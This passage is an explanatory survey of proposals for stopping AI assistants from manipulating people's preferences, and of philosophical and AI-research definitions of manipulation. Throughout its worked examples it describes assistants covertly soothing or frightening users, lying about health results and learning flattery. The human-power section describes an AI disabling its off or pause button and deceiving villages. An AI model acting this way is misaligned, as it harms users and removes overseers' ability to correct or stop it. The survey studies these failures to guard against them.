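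An unriggable process may still leave the AI some influence. The assistant could toss a coin and talk Alice into whichever sport came up. The chances are still even, so this doesn't tilt the result towards swimming, but the coin toss determines which sport she ends up wanting. An uninfluenceable process also rules this out, because what the AI learns depends only on facts outside its control. For example, Alice might have written down her preferred sport and sealed it in an envelope before anyone installed the assistant. The assistant can decide when to open the envelope but can't change what is inside. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* compares this kind of learning to ordinary Bayesian updating on evidence. It also proves that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one.

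An uninfluenceable process stops the assistant from manipulating the goal, but it doesn't stop the assistant from manipulating the person to achieve it. If the goal in the envelope is "swim every day", the assistant can't gain by changing what counts as success, but it can still frighten Alice into swimming. The reluctant poet was harmed this way in Carroll and colleagues' model, where the assistant kept pursuing his original ambition however unhappy it made him. The goal in the envelope also goes out of date. Alice could write a new one each year, but by then the assistant would have had a year to influence what she wrote.

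Armstrong suggests in *Optimisation in manipulating humans* that one could define people's preferences counterfactually, for instance as those they would have had without the AI's interference. He adds that it isn't clear how to do this. Someone who has used an assistant since childhood could have lived many different lives without it, and her preferences might differ in each.

He also considers a way to detect manipulation without settling that question. Suppose the designers multiply all the points for running by ten, so that helping a runner is now worth 50. This makes no difference to what Alice ends up wanting if the assistant can only discover her preferences, but if it can change her mind, it will now try to turn her into a runner. One could therefore rescale the goals and see whether people's final preferences follow. But the test fails to detect manipulation if the assistant turns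 Alice into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is useful under almost any scoring, so the assistant would produce one whatever the numbers were.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will change what people want and tries to limit how much. It compares a person's preferences under the AI's policy with her preferences under a baseline policy, and sets two limits on the difference. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, a policy is allowed only if

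Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a cumulative budget and δ is a bound on each step.

Suppose Alice divides her free evenings 70/30 between reading and watching videos. Without the AI, she would drift to 65/35 over the year, but with it she ends up at 55/45. If we measure distance by the share of evenings she spends reading, the AI is responsible for a divergence of 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. The other 0.05 of her total change of 0.15 would have happened anyway. The policy is forbidden if δ is 0.05, but passes this part of the test if δ is 0.12.

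The budget adds up the gap at every step, including steps at which the AI does nothing new. If the gap of 0.10 opens in January and stays open, it uses 0.10 of the budget every month, and a budget of 0.5 runs out after May. To stay within the budget, the AI would have to avoid changing Alice or move her back towards her old path. If it had helped her to enjoy exercise, this rule could require it to talk her out of exercising. A budget that counted only new influence at each step would avoid this. The bound on each step also caps the size of the gap, although *Constructive Alignment* presents it as a limit on speed. The AI could therefore open the whole permitted gap in a single step.

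The formula also compares average preferences, so it misses changes that cancel out. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to raise Alice's reading to 85 per cent of her evenings or lower it to 45 per cent. The average is 65 per cent, the same as without the AI, so the measured divergence is zero. It is also zero for a system that drives equal numbers of people towards opposite political extremes, if one averages over users. Comparing the full range of outcomes under each policy, as Carroll and colleagues do in defining influence, would detect both changes.

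The baseline is harder to set. *Constructive Alignment* allows baselines other than how people would be if the AI did nothing, and suggests that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. It also says that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when people are already on a path that involves addiction, discrimination or violence. A budget measured from that path would limit how far an AI could help someone leave it.

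Since the budget doesn't distinguish a shift produced by good evidence from one produced by fear, the proposal adds other constraints. One forbids policies that increase a person's factual errors on matters that shape her preferences. This would stop the assistant from falsely telling Alice that her test results are harmless. Another requires that people, looking back at the end of the period, still endorse what happened to them, as Alice does in the original story. The proposal leaves open how to measure preferences, how large the budgets should be and who sets them, so for now it is more a research plan than something a company could apply.

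### Rewarding options instead of satisfaction

One could also reward an AI for what people are able to do, whether or not they are satisfied. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power by how many different goals she could achieve. If V(g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g, allowing for her limited knowledge and reasoning, her power is

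W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have and ζ is a number above 1, such as 2. If Alice can choose with certainty among eight ways to spend her Saturday, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Setting ζ above 1 makes reliable options count for more. Two certain outcomes give her 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four outcomes in all, gives her 0.

The AI doesn't know or guess which goals people have, so it gains nothing from making Alice content with fewer options. It loses points if it locks her card. Heitzig and Potham also add up different people's power with a formula in which giving more options to someone who already has at least two can't make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. In their experiment, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid of squares. In all five training runs, a robot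 learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach.

But if actual goals don't count, the AI can change them without lowering the score. Suppose it brainwashes Alice into caring about nothing except stamp collecting. She could still spend her Saturday in any of the eight ways if she wanted to, so she still has 3 bits. If the brainwashing also makes her a more disciplined planner who could carry out any of sixteen plans, she has 4 bits, and the AI has an incentive to brainwash her.

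Related proposals have the same weakness. Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that AI should aim to empower people. In the comments on Steven Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Cannell grants that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He thinks any approach to alignment will face this trade-off. The essay itself considers "Vingean agency", which recognises something as an agent if an observer can predict what it will achieve better than how it will achieve it. Someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still pass this test if she made clever plans to get them.

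Heitzig and Potham themselves list other worrying incentives. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would leave everybody worse off. For example, if each village keeps to its fishing quota only when it thinks the others do, the AI might tell all of them that the others are complying when they aren't. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, since its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help, and it might even disable its pause button if it thought itself helpful enough. Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI would do such things only when they increased people's total power, so it isn't clear that they are bad. That reply assumes that the formula captures everything that matters about power, and the stamp collector example suggests that it doesn't. They propose an added penalty to discourage the AI from lying about how others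 will behave, and call for independent attempts to find further faults.

### Later outcomes, in a role the user chooses

Anderson and colleagues make the more practical proposal that every language model provider offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. A user who turned it on would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the matter through with her, and a coach challenges her. If the assistant pushed back, it would have to give a brief reason based on her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or switch roles.

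Part of the training signal would come from users who agree to answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about their regrets and their progress towards their goals. Since these answers are expensive to collect, Anderson and colleagues also describe cheaper substitutes. Developers could score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty, or train a model to predict later outcomes from part of a conversation.

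This would correct much of the flattery, because comforting replies that users later regret would lose their advantage. Users who choose a coach also give a kind of advance consent to being challenged by the assistant, and there was no such consent to Alice's soothing.

A follow-up survey doesn't remove the incentive to change people and may strengthen it. In Carroll and colleagues' model, influence is worthwhile for the system when it takes enough of the future into account, and the survey makes it take more into account. The person also answers after the coach has influenced her, so soothing her would still lower the regret she reports. She can overrule the coach, which protects her while she disagrees with it, but she is unlikely to do so once it has changed her mind.

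Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by pointing to user choice, reversibility and transparency. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to check those too. They also want limits on manipulation, which would have to come from something like the other designs.

### Penalties that also fall on teaching

One of Byrnes's two objections to many of these designs is that true information changes what people want. If an AI loses points whenever a person's wants differ from what they would have been had it done nothing, it loses points when it changes them by telling her the truth.

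Byrnes criticises a stopgap proposed by Max Harms, who works on AI that would accept human correction. Harms admits that he can't formally define the difference between good counsel and manipulation, and suggests penalising the AI for both. Harms himself calls this a bad choice, since it would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes originally thought that Harms had understated the problem.

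Harms replied that he meant the penalty to cover only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. If he is about to go shopping and the AI tells him that the store is closed, his plan changes but his values don't, so there is no penalty. The AI should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless it needs to do so to cancel out some other pressure on him. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but he still doesn't see how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

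Under this reply, the assistant can still give a great deal of ordinary help. It can tell Alice what weekly burgers do to her arteries, because she already wants to stay alive. But it still can't tell her the stories about pigs, even though they might all be true and many people would be glad to have heard them. Harms accepts this loss because he worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how capable the AI is. Refusing to hear true stories from a friend seems excessive, but it is a more reasonable precaution against a system that can choose, from millions of true stories, the ten that would change someone most.

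Developers may also struggle to separate plans from values. Carroll and colleagues doubted that values could be separated from beliefs and moods using the feedback people actually give. A path-specific objective faces the same difficulty. An arithmetic tutor can raise a pupil's marks only by changing what is in her mind, so if her whole mind counts as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for teaching. Its designers have to protect her political beliefs but not her knowledge of arithmetic. Separating the two is easy in this case but much harder for a history tutor, whose lessons can also change a pupil's political beliefs.

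Byrnes also considers using as a baseline what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Moving her towards that conclusion would count as counsel, and moving her away from it as manipulation. This baseline would permit teaching, but the doubts about whether ideal reflection has a single result apply here too, and Byrnes has no idea how to train an AI to aim at that result.

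The human-power objective largely avoids this first objection because it does not penalise changing what people want, which is also why it permits the brainwashing. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to inform people and teach them skills, because people who know more can achieve more goals.

### Indifference and good explanations

The second objection concerns an AI that provides relevant information but has no goals about what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation quite well, because the AI never selects information to push people in a particular direction. But he worries that such an AI would be bad at explaining things. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and get people to understand them. Someone who explains a difficult idea well notices where the listener is confused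 and tries again with a better example. The explainer is trying to change the listener's beliefs, which affect what she wants.

One commenter replied that the AI could aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments, without aiming for them to accept the conclusion. If people understood a warning and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try further to persuade them. This seems to be the best answer, because one can partly test understanding without asking for agreement. Alice might explain in her own words why her doctor is worried, answer a question about a new case, and still order the burger. To score well on such tests, a tutor would have to help her understand the argument, but would not need to change what she eats.

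It leaves the AI free, however, to choose which arguments to explain, and a person who fully understands five arguments for a view and none against it will probably come to hold the view. Designers could also require the AI to explain the best opposing arguments, but somebody would have to judge which arguments are best. Any teacher may also be tempted to treat disagreement as a sign that the pupil hasn't understood yet. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and asked how anyone could tell whether they were one themselves.

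One commenter suggested letting the AI influence people's beliefs only on questions they have asked it, and without regard to what they will do with the answers. For example, an AI helping a company write rules for future models could leave a note explaining why it thought a rule was unwise, but it could not frame the whole discussion to get a different rule. The commenter accepted that this would lose some of the benefit Byrnes wants, and shared his worry that an AI with strong goals of its own would gradually weaken such guidelines.

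## Philosophical accounts of what makes influence manipulative

A rule that lets an AI teach people but forbids it to manipulate them requires a way to tell the two apart. Philosophers working on this problem have mostly considered human manipulators. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and his honest arguments have failed. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, nag, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation, although they work in very different ways.

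Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates persuasion and coercion with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she points out that shoppers stay out longer in summer or openly offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she leaves them only one acceptable option, for example by holding a gun to their heads. In both cases the staff know what she is doing and can explain afterwards why they stayed.

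The definition of manipulation as influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is too broad, though. Dressing up for a job interview is neither, but as Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, it doesn't look like manipulation. Another option is to define manipulation as wrongful influence. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to such definitions because we would have to decide that an act was wrong before calling it manipulation, so calling it manipulation would give us no reason to condemn it.

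### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Either the target is unaware of the influence, or the manipulator has undermined the assumptions that would normally let the target notice it.

They support this with two cases about someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one, her friends want her to drink with them, so they keep putting the finest martinis in front of her until she gives in. In the other, different friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking, which she agrees she shouldn't do. Without telling her why, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will probably see them. She reads the articles and stays sober. Susser and colleagues think that only the second group manipulates her, even though she makes the better choice, because she could see what the first group was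 doing and weigh it, but she didn't realise that the second group had arranged a decision she thought was her own.

The obvious counterexamples are tactics that everyone can see. A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and guilt trips are often blatant. Klenk adds the "roach motel", a website design that makes cancelling a subscription so tiresome that people give up, even though they know what the company is doing. Susser and colleagues reply to cases of open guilt and temptation that if the target can't resist, the influencer has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons. This preserves the definition by moving many familiar examples into other categories. The reply seems strained when applied to a parent who buys the phone after a week of nagging, since people wouldn't normally call that coercion, and wanting peace and quiet is not always a bad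 reason.

It is also hard to say exactly what has to be visible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because smokers can tell roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to use the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking.

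On this account, influence can be manipulative even if its purpose is benevolent, but not if it is disclosed. Alice's assistant manipulates her if it soothes her without her noticing. If it first told her that it was about to soothe her because contented users give higher ratings, the influence would be open and so not manipulative, even if it worked just as well. Klenk also sees a moral problem with this account, because if exposure is enough to end manipulation, it is tempting to tell victims to get better at spotting it instead of telling manipulators to stop.

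### Getting around reason

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. The clearest case is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking. Irving's tactics don't bypass Tonya's reasoning as completely. When he makes her feel guilty, she still deliberates, but her guilt is one of the things she considers.

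A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, including graphic pictures of the dangers of texting while driving and perhaps asking a child to imagine how she would feel if someone hit her. One could reply that emotions are often a reasonable response to the facts, but this requires saying which appeals to emotion are reasonable, which the definition was supposed to settle.

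Gorin doubts that manipulators always threaten rationality. Suppose a company finds that customers who diet renew their subscriptions more often, so its assistant gives Alice sound arguments for eating better. She follows and accepts them, and nothing has gone wrong in her thinking. But the assistant would have given her horoscopes if those had led to more renewals. If this is manipulation, the fault must lie in how the assistant chose its arguments.

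According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, rather than bypass it, in order to make it fail. The target then either doesn't do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The second possibility means that even a benevolent influencer can manipulate. If the assistant gets Alice to give up burgers by convincing her that her colleagues laugh at her, she does what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason, so Renzo would still count it as manipulation.

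Jason Hanna's version allows more helpful influence. He suggests that the manipulator intentionally uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. An assistant might show Alice a vivid picture of a blocked artery because she tends to ignore statistics. If the picture leads her to give the risk about as much weight as it deserves, her deliberation has improved, so the picture isn't manipulative on this account. Both versions still need to specify which reasons count, since the reasons Alice sees may differ from those a doctor would give her.

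### Trickery and the target's interests

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago violates all of these ideals when he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational jealousy. The account also explains how an open guilt trip can be manipulative, since the victim feels more guilt than she should. It gives a benevolent influencer fairly clear guidance. For example, the assistant may frighten Alice only as much as her test results warrant.

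Pressure is the main difficulty, because someone can give in to a sulking friend without holding a false belief. Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. But giving in may not be a mistake, since a person may sensibly decide that the quarrel isn't worth having. *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises another objection, that violating these ideals is a side effect of manipulation and not its aim. A fraudster, for example, wants the victim's money and would be just as satisfied to get it without causing any false beliefs.

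In Noggle's 1996 account, the relevant ideals are the influencer's own. Someone who sincerely believes that vaccines are poison can terrify parents without manipulating them, because he is trying to make them feel what he thinks they should feel. Anne Barnhill uses ideals that don't depend on the influencer's opinion. She also counts influence as manipulative only if it makes the target fall short of those ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways unlikely to be in the target's interest in that situation.

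White lies seem to be a counterexample, since they can be manipulative and still help the person. Barnhill can reply that the influence need only be of a kind that "typically" does harm. False beliefs about one's health usually do harm, so lying to Alice about her test results would count as manipulation even on the rare occasion when it helped her. But if unrealistic optimism before an operation usually benefits patients, a doctor who encouraged it would not be manipulating them, even if the doctor knew it was unrealistic. This makes Barnhill's account the most permissive for an AI that maximises welfare, because the AI could encourage any kind of illusion that generally benefits people.

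### Pressure short of coercion

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden, Beauchamp and King, 1986) describes a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The drug is medically necessary, but the patient isn't convinced of that. He takes it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. The book classifies such in-between cases, where refusing would be awkward but possible, as manipulation, even though the drug is good for the patient's health.

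Iago tricks Othello without putting any pressure on him, so manipulation doesn't require pressure. Most defenders of the pressure account accept this and claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. Pressure probably isn't sufficient either, since an offer of overtime pay also puts some pressure on the sales team. In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a weakness they believe will leave the target unable to resist. By that standard, the doctor manipulates his patient if he is counting on the patient's need for approval, but perhaps not if he is only being frank about his own feelings.

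### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes manipulation as careless influence. His later paper calls it indifferent influence and sets two conditions: the influence must aim at some goal, and the influencer must have chosen the method for some purpose other than revealing reasons to the target.

Klenk's account fits automated systems better than most of its rivals. Suppose a website tests several designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most, which happens to have a misleading button. Nobody intended to trick anyone, so this isn't manipulation on accounts that require an intention to trick. Susser and colleagues' account also excludes it, because they require that someone intended the influence to be hidden. On Klenk's account, the method is manipulative because the website would have adopted whichever design sold most. The Stanford entry mentions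 several other responses to such cases: dropping the requirement of intent altogether, saying that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or tracing the fault to designers who took too little care.

When a pure welfare maximiser explains something honestly, it does so only because that produces the most welfare, not to show Alice the reasons. By Klenk's criterion, it therefore manipulates her even when everything it tells her is true and helpful, unless her understanding is part of the welfare it maximises.

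This is hard to accept if its explanations are as good as a good teacher's. Klenk himself sees a risk that generative AI will count as manipulative by definition, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. As a first step towards a test, he suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A welfare maximiser would pass that test as long as honesty was the best way to raise welfare, but would start to fail when flattery worked better.

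The interview suit is also a difficult case for Klenk's account, because the candidate chooses it for its effect. Klenk could reply that the suit shows the employer a reason to hire the candidate, namely that he takes the job seriously, but this reply is less convincing for an expensive haircut.

### Manipulation for the victim's own good

Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems justified, but an honest way of stopping her would have been better. Philosophers call his manipulation *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, even though other reasons outweigh it.

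It is less clear what that reason is. It can't be harm to Tonya, who benefits. It might be that Irving weakens her autonomy for an evening, even though he protects it in the long run. Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy is the explanation, because manipulated people still make their own choices, and falling in love often involves harmless manipulation. Renzo argues that Irving imposes an end on Tonya, even if she shares it, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad, because he counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as quietly calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly.

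Subtracting this wrong from a welfare score would not reliably prevent it, as the arithmetic of Alice's diet showed. But the case for Irving depends on more than a large benefit, since he also had no honest method that would work in time. As an AI's abilities grow, benevolent manipulation becomes easier for it but harder to justify, because an AI that explains things well and talks to Alice every day for months will seldom lack an honest method.

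### Nudges and people's own judgment

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, placing food at eye level in a cafeteria makes customers more likely to take it. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10 per cent die.

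Defenders of nudging say that the surgeon has to frame the choice one way or the other. The Stanford entry replies that a man on a crowded train is bound to bump into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By this definition, nutrition labels are not manipulative. Susser and colleagues have doubts about Minnesota's message that 90 per cent of residents pay their taxes because, although the message was true, its purpose may have been hidden.

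In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to keep the nudger's own values out of the judgment, and it works fairly well when people have settled preferences before they are nudged. For example, a diner who already wants to lose weight can say whether finding the salad first helped.

However, the nudge may also produce the judgment that is supposed to justify it. Suppose an employer signs up half its new staff for a running club and the other half for a choir. If both groups come to love their activity, each nudge made people better off as judged by themselves, but the opposite nudge would have done so too. Sunstein conceded in a 2018 article that when a nudge shapes people's later preferences, this criterion may not identify a single best option. An employer can shape preferences this way for a few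 hobbies, but if an AI could do it for almost any way of life, the criterion would exclude almost nothing. Richard Pettigrew's condition, that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it, would exclude more.

### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

The trickery account is clearest when applied to beliefs, because a belief can be false. If the assistant lies to Alice about her test results, she can check them with her doctor.

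It is much less clear what is wrong with the assistant getting Alice to care less about living to eighty. Noggle says we should desire what we have reason to want, but people disagree about how much reason Alice has to want a long life. If her reasons come from her own desires, weakening the desire may also have weakened the reason. The hidden influence account avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on what she ought to want. Under that account, the same change would not be manipulative if the assistant made it openly.

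Philosophers of autonomy have therefore asked what makes a preference a person's own, and the tests they propose don't depend on whether the preference is good.

### Endorsement and how it arose

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. He compared a drug addict who hates his craving and wants it not to move him with one who is glad to have it. Only the first addict's craving is alien to him. On this view, a person's meta-preferences determine which of her preferences are really her own. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the 1970s.

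Like Parfit's global preferences, this test rules out his addictive drug but not the soothing of Alice, who ends up approving of it. Critics of Frankfurt have also asked why a second-order desire should have special authority, since someone else can implant it just as they can a craving. The same question arises about any third-order desire we test it against.

Dworkin tried to address this by requiring "procedural independence": a person's endorsement counts only if nobody has subverted their reflection, for example by hypnosis or manipulation. This requirement seems right, but because it already refers to manipulation, using it to define manipulation would be circular.

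In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman looks instead at how a preference developed. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. This improves on Frankfurt's test because someone can be content with a preference and still be appalled to learn where it came from. It also gives the right result for many adaptive preferences. A woman who was happy to be subservient might change her mind once she saw how her upbringing had prepared her for it.

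Suppose Alice reads a full record of how the assistant soothed her. If the assistant changed only her attitude to her health, she may be horrified, and the test works. But the assistant may also have taught her to regard being soothed as a kindness. She can then think about the record as clearly as ever and find nothing to object to, because the standards she applies have changed along with the preference. Klenk considers a similar case, in which a generative AI system changes users' views of manipulation until they regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion. He thinks designers shouldn't entirely revise their theory of manipulation to match users' new views.

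Alice would have objected beforehand, but that doesn't show that the influence was manipulative, since a lifelong conspiracy theorist would also object to a teacher who was about to change his mind with good evidence. We also can't discard every endorsement that rests on standards a person got from someone else, because everyone learns standards for reflection from parents, schools and friends.

A more promising approach is to examine the method of influence, without asking whether anyone approves of it. Alan Strudler suggests that a person is manipulated if a chain of events changes her behaviour only because she is unaware of it. In principle, one can test for this by telling some people in advance exactly how the assistant will try to change them and checking whether the attempt still works. Good evidence should usually still persuade people after such a warning, while covert flattery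 often won't. However, the test doesn't detect open guilt trips, and an AI with enough time could first get people to stop minding the warning.

### Where the accounts agree and where they split

None of these accounts classifies an honest argument, offered openly because it is a good one, as manipulation. Nearly all of them classify Iago's treatment of Othello as manipulation. Most imply that manipulation can benefit its target, although Barnhill's definition allows this in fewer cases than the others. The accounts differ on less extreme cases, roughly as follows.

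| Account | Friends secretly post accurate articles to stop someone drinking | Someone openly uses exaggerated guilt to get his way | An assistant gives sound arguments only because they sell subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative if the user can't tell why it gives them |
| Subverting reason | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
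| Trickery | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Barnhill's version of trickery | Not manipulative | Manipulative if such guilt usually harms people | Not manipulative |
| Pressure | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Carelessness | Depends on whether they chose the articles to show her reasons | Manipulative | Manipulative |

One could combine the accounts and call an influence manipulative if it meets any of the criteria. Klenk warns that the combination inherits the false positives of every criterion, and that a remedy for one kind of manipulation may not work on another. For example, a disclaimer reveals a hidden influence but doesn't make it easier to leave a roach motel. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will succeed. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on one. We can name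 the feature that prompted the complaint, such as the secrecy or the exaggerated guilt, and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem.

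## Working definitions of manipulation for AI systems

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation describe a person acting with intent. Iago wants Othello to be jealous, and Susser and colleagues require that somebody meant the influence to stay hidden. But a chatbot may come to flatter its users without anyone at the company planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses two ways this can happen. A language model learns to imitate human writing, some of which is manipulative. And a system trained on feedback tends to keep whatever behaviour leads to approval, clicks or viewing time. For example, a recommender might steer people into a very long video series because those who have watched ten episodes feel they ought to finish.

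Laws against manipulation and deception differ on whether they require intent. In the United States, market manipulation is illegal only if it is intentional, while UK rules don't require intent. Most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require it either, but courts still treat proof of intent as key evidence. They have little precedent for determining an algorithm's intent.

### Four features to test for

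Carroll and colleagues organise the possible definitions of manipulation around four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss how one might test a system for each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward, or lowers its error score, during training. Causal influence diagrams can show such an incentive as a path from the system's action, through the person, to its score. Drawing the diagram correctly is difficult. The objective "predict the next word" doesn't mention influence, but it favours manipulative replies if the training text contains them, so one has to examine the data as well as the objective. One also has to decide whether to draw the person's beliefs and preferences as separate items, and the system's internal categories may not match either choice.

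A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to act on it, so Carroll and colleagues also consider intent, which they define by the system's behaviour. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Having intent in this sense does not imply that the system is conscious, and its designers remain responsible for what they built.

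Ashton, one of the four authors, had earlier proposed a more detailed test. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to check in a language model because its knowledge of the world is encoded in billions of numbers. Researchers can avoid this problem with a behavioural test, in which they change the situation and watch how the system responds. Suppose Alice's sister starts reminding her about her test results, so that the assistant's soothing stops working. If the assistant switches to hinting that the sister worries too much, its influence looks planned. If it keeps repeating the same remarks, the soothing looks more like a habit left over from training.

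A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad. During training, a system tries actions partly at random, and one of these might be covert, harmful and well rewarded. It seems wrong to call the system manipulative for something it did once by accident.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers could ask her, but she may be mistaken, and people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests. A less direct method is to test whether users understand the system well enough to predict what it will do. It is unclear what users need to know for the influence not to count as covert. For example, a user might know that she is talking to an AI but not that its makers trained it on satisfaction ratings.

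Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. Guilt trips are a problem for this view because they can be manipulative even when they are open. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, therefore treat covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

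One test for harm is whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted. This needs a baseline, and any baseline involves value judgements. For instance, people will disagree about whether a news recommender that moves someone to the left politically has made her worse off. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include any tutoring program that works. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users about their meta-preferences, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. But a platform may profit from ignoring the answers, and some of the answers may not deserve respect.

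An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Franklin and colleagues, combined three of the features in a definition. An AI system manipulates a person or another agent if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change them intentionally and without their noticing. The words "as if" allow researchers to apply the definition to a system's behaviour without settling what goes on inside it. The definition doesn't require harm, so it also covers a system that manipulates someone for her own good.

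Kenton and co-authors had proposed a different definition for language agents in 2021. It requires that the person's response benefit the AI, which can be checked against the AI's objective, but it does not require intent. The signs of manipulation are that the AI bypassed the person's rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state, or made her face repercussions. These roughly match the philosophical accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. Kenton and co-authors admit that their definition is broad and might include a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions.

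Whichever definition researchers adopt, they have to choose between studying real or simulated systems, and real or simulated people. Simulating people is inexpensive and harms nobody, but researchers have to assume how preferences change, which is poorly understood. Studying real users of a deployed product avoids that assumption, but it usually requires permission from the company, which has little reason to help someone show that its product manipulates people.

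### Harm in the process and in the outcome

Researchers at Google DeepMind use definitions that El-Sayed and co-authors set out in 2024, including for the experiments with people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Under these definitions, persuasion is any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Manipulation includes deception but not coercion.

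The scheme separates two kinds of harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, which is the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning. It leads to outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

Before releasing a model, a developer can observe what it writes but can't yet see how it will affect its users. It is also unethical to cause serious harm just to test whether a model can. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and measure changes in beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

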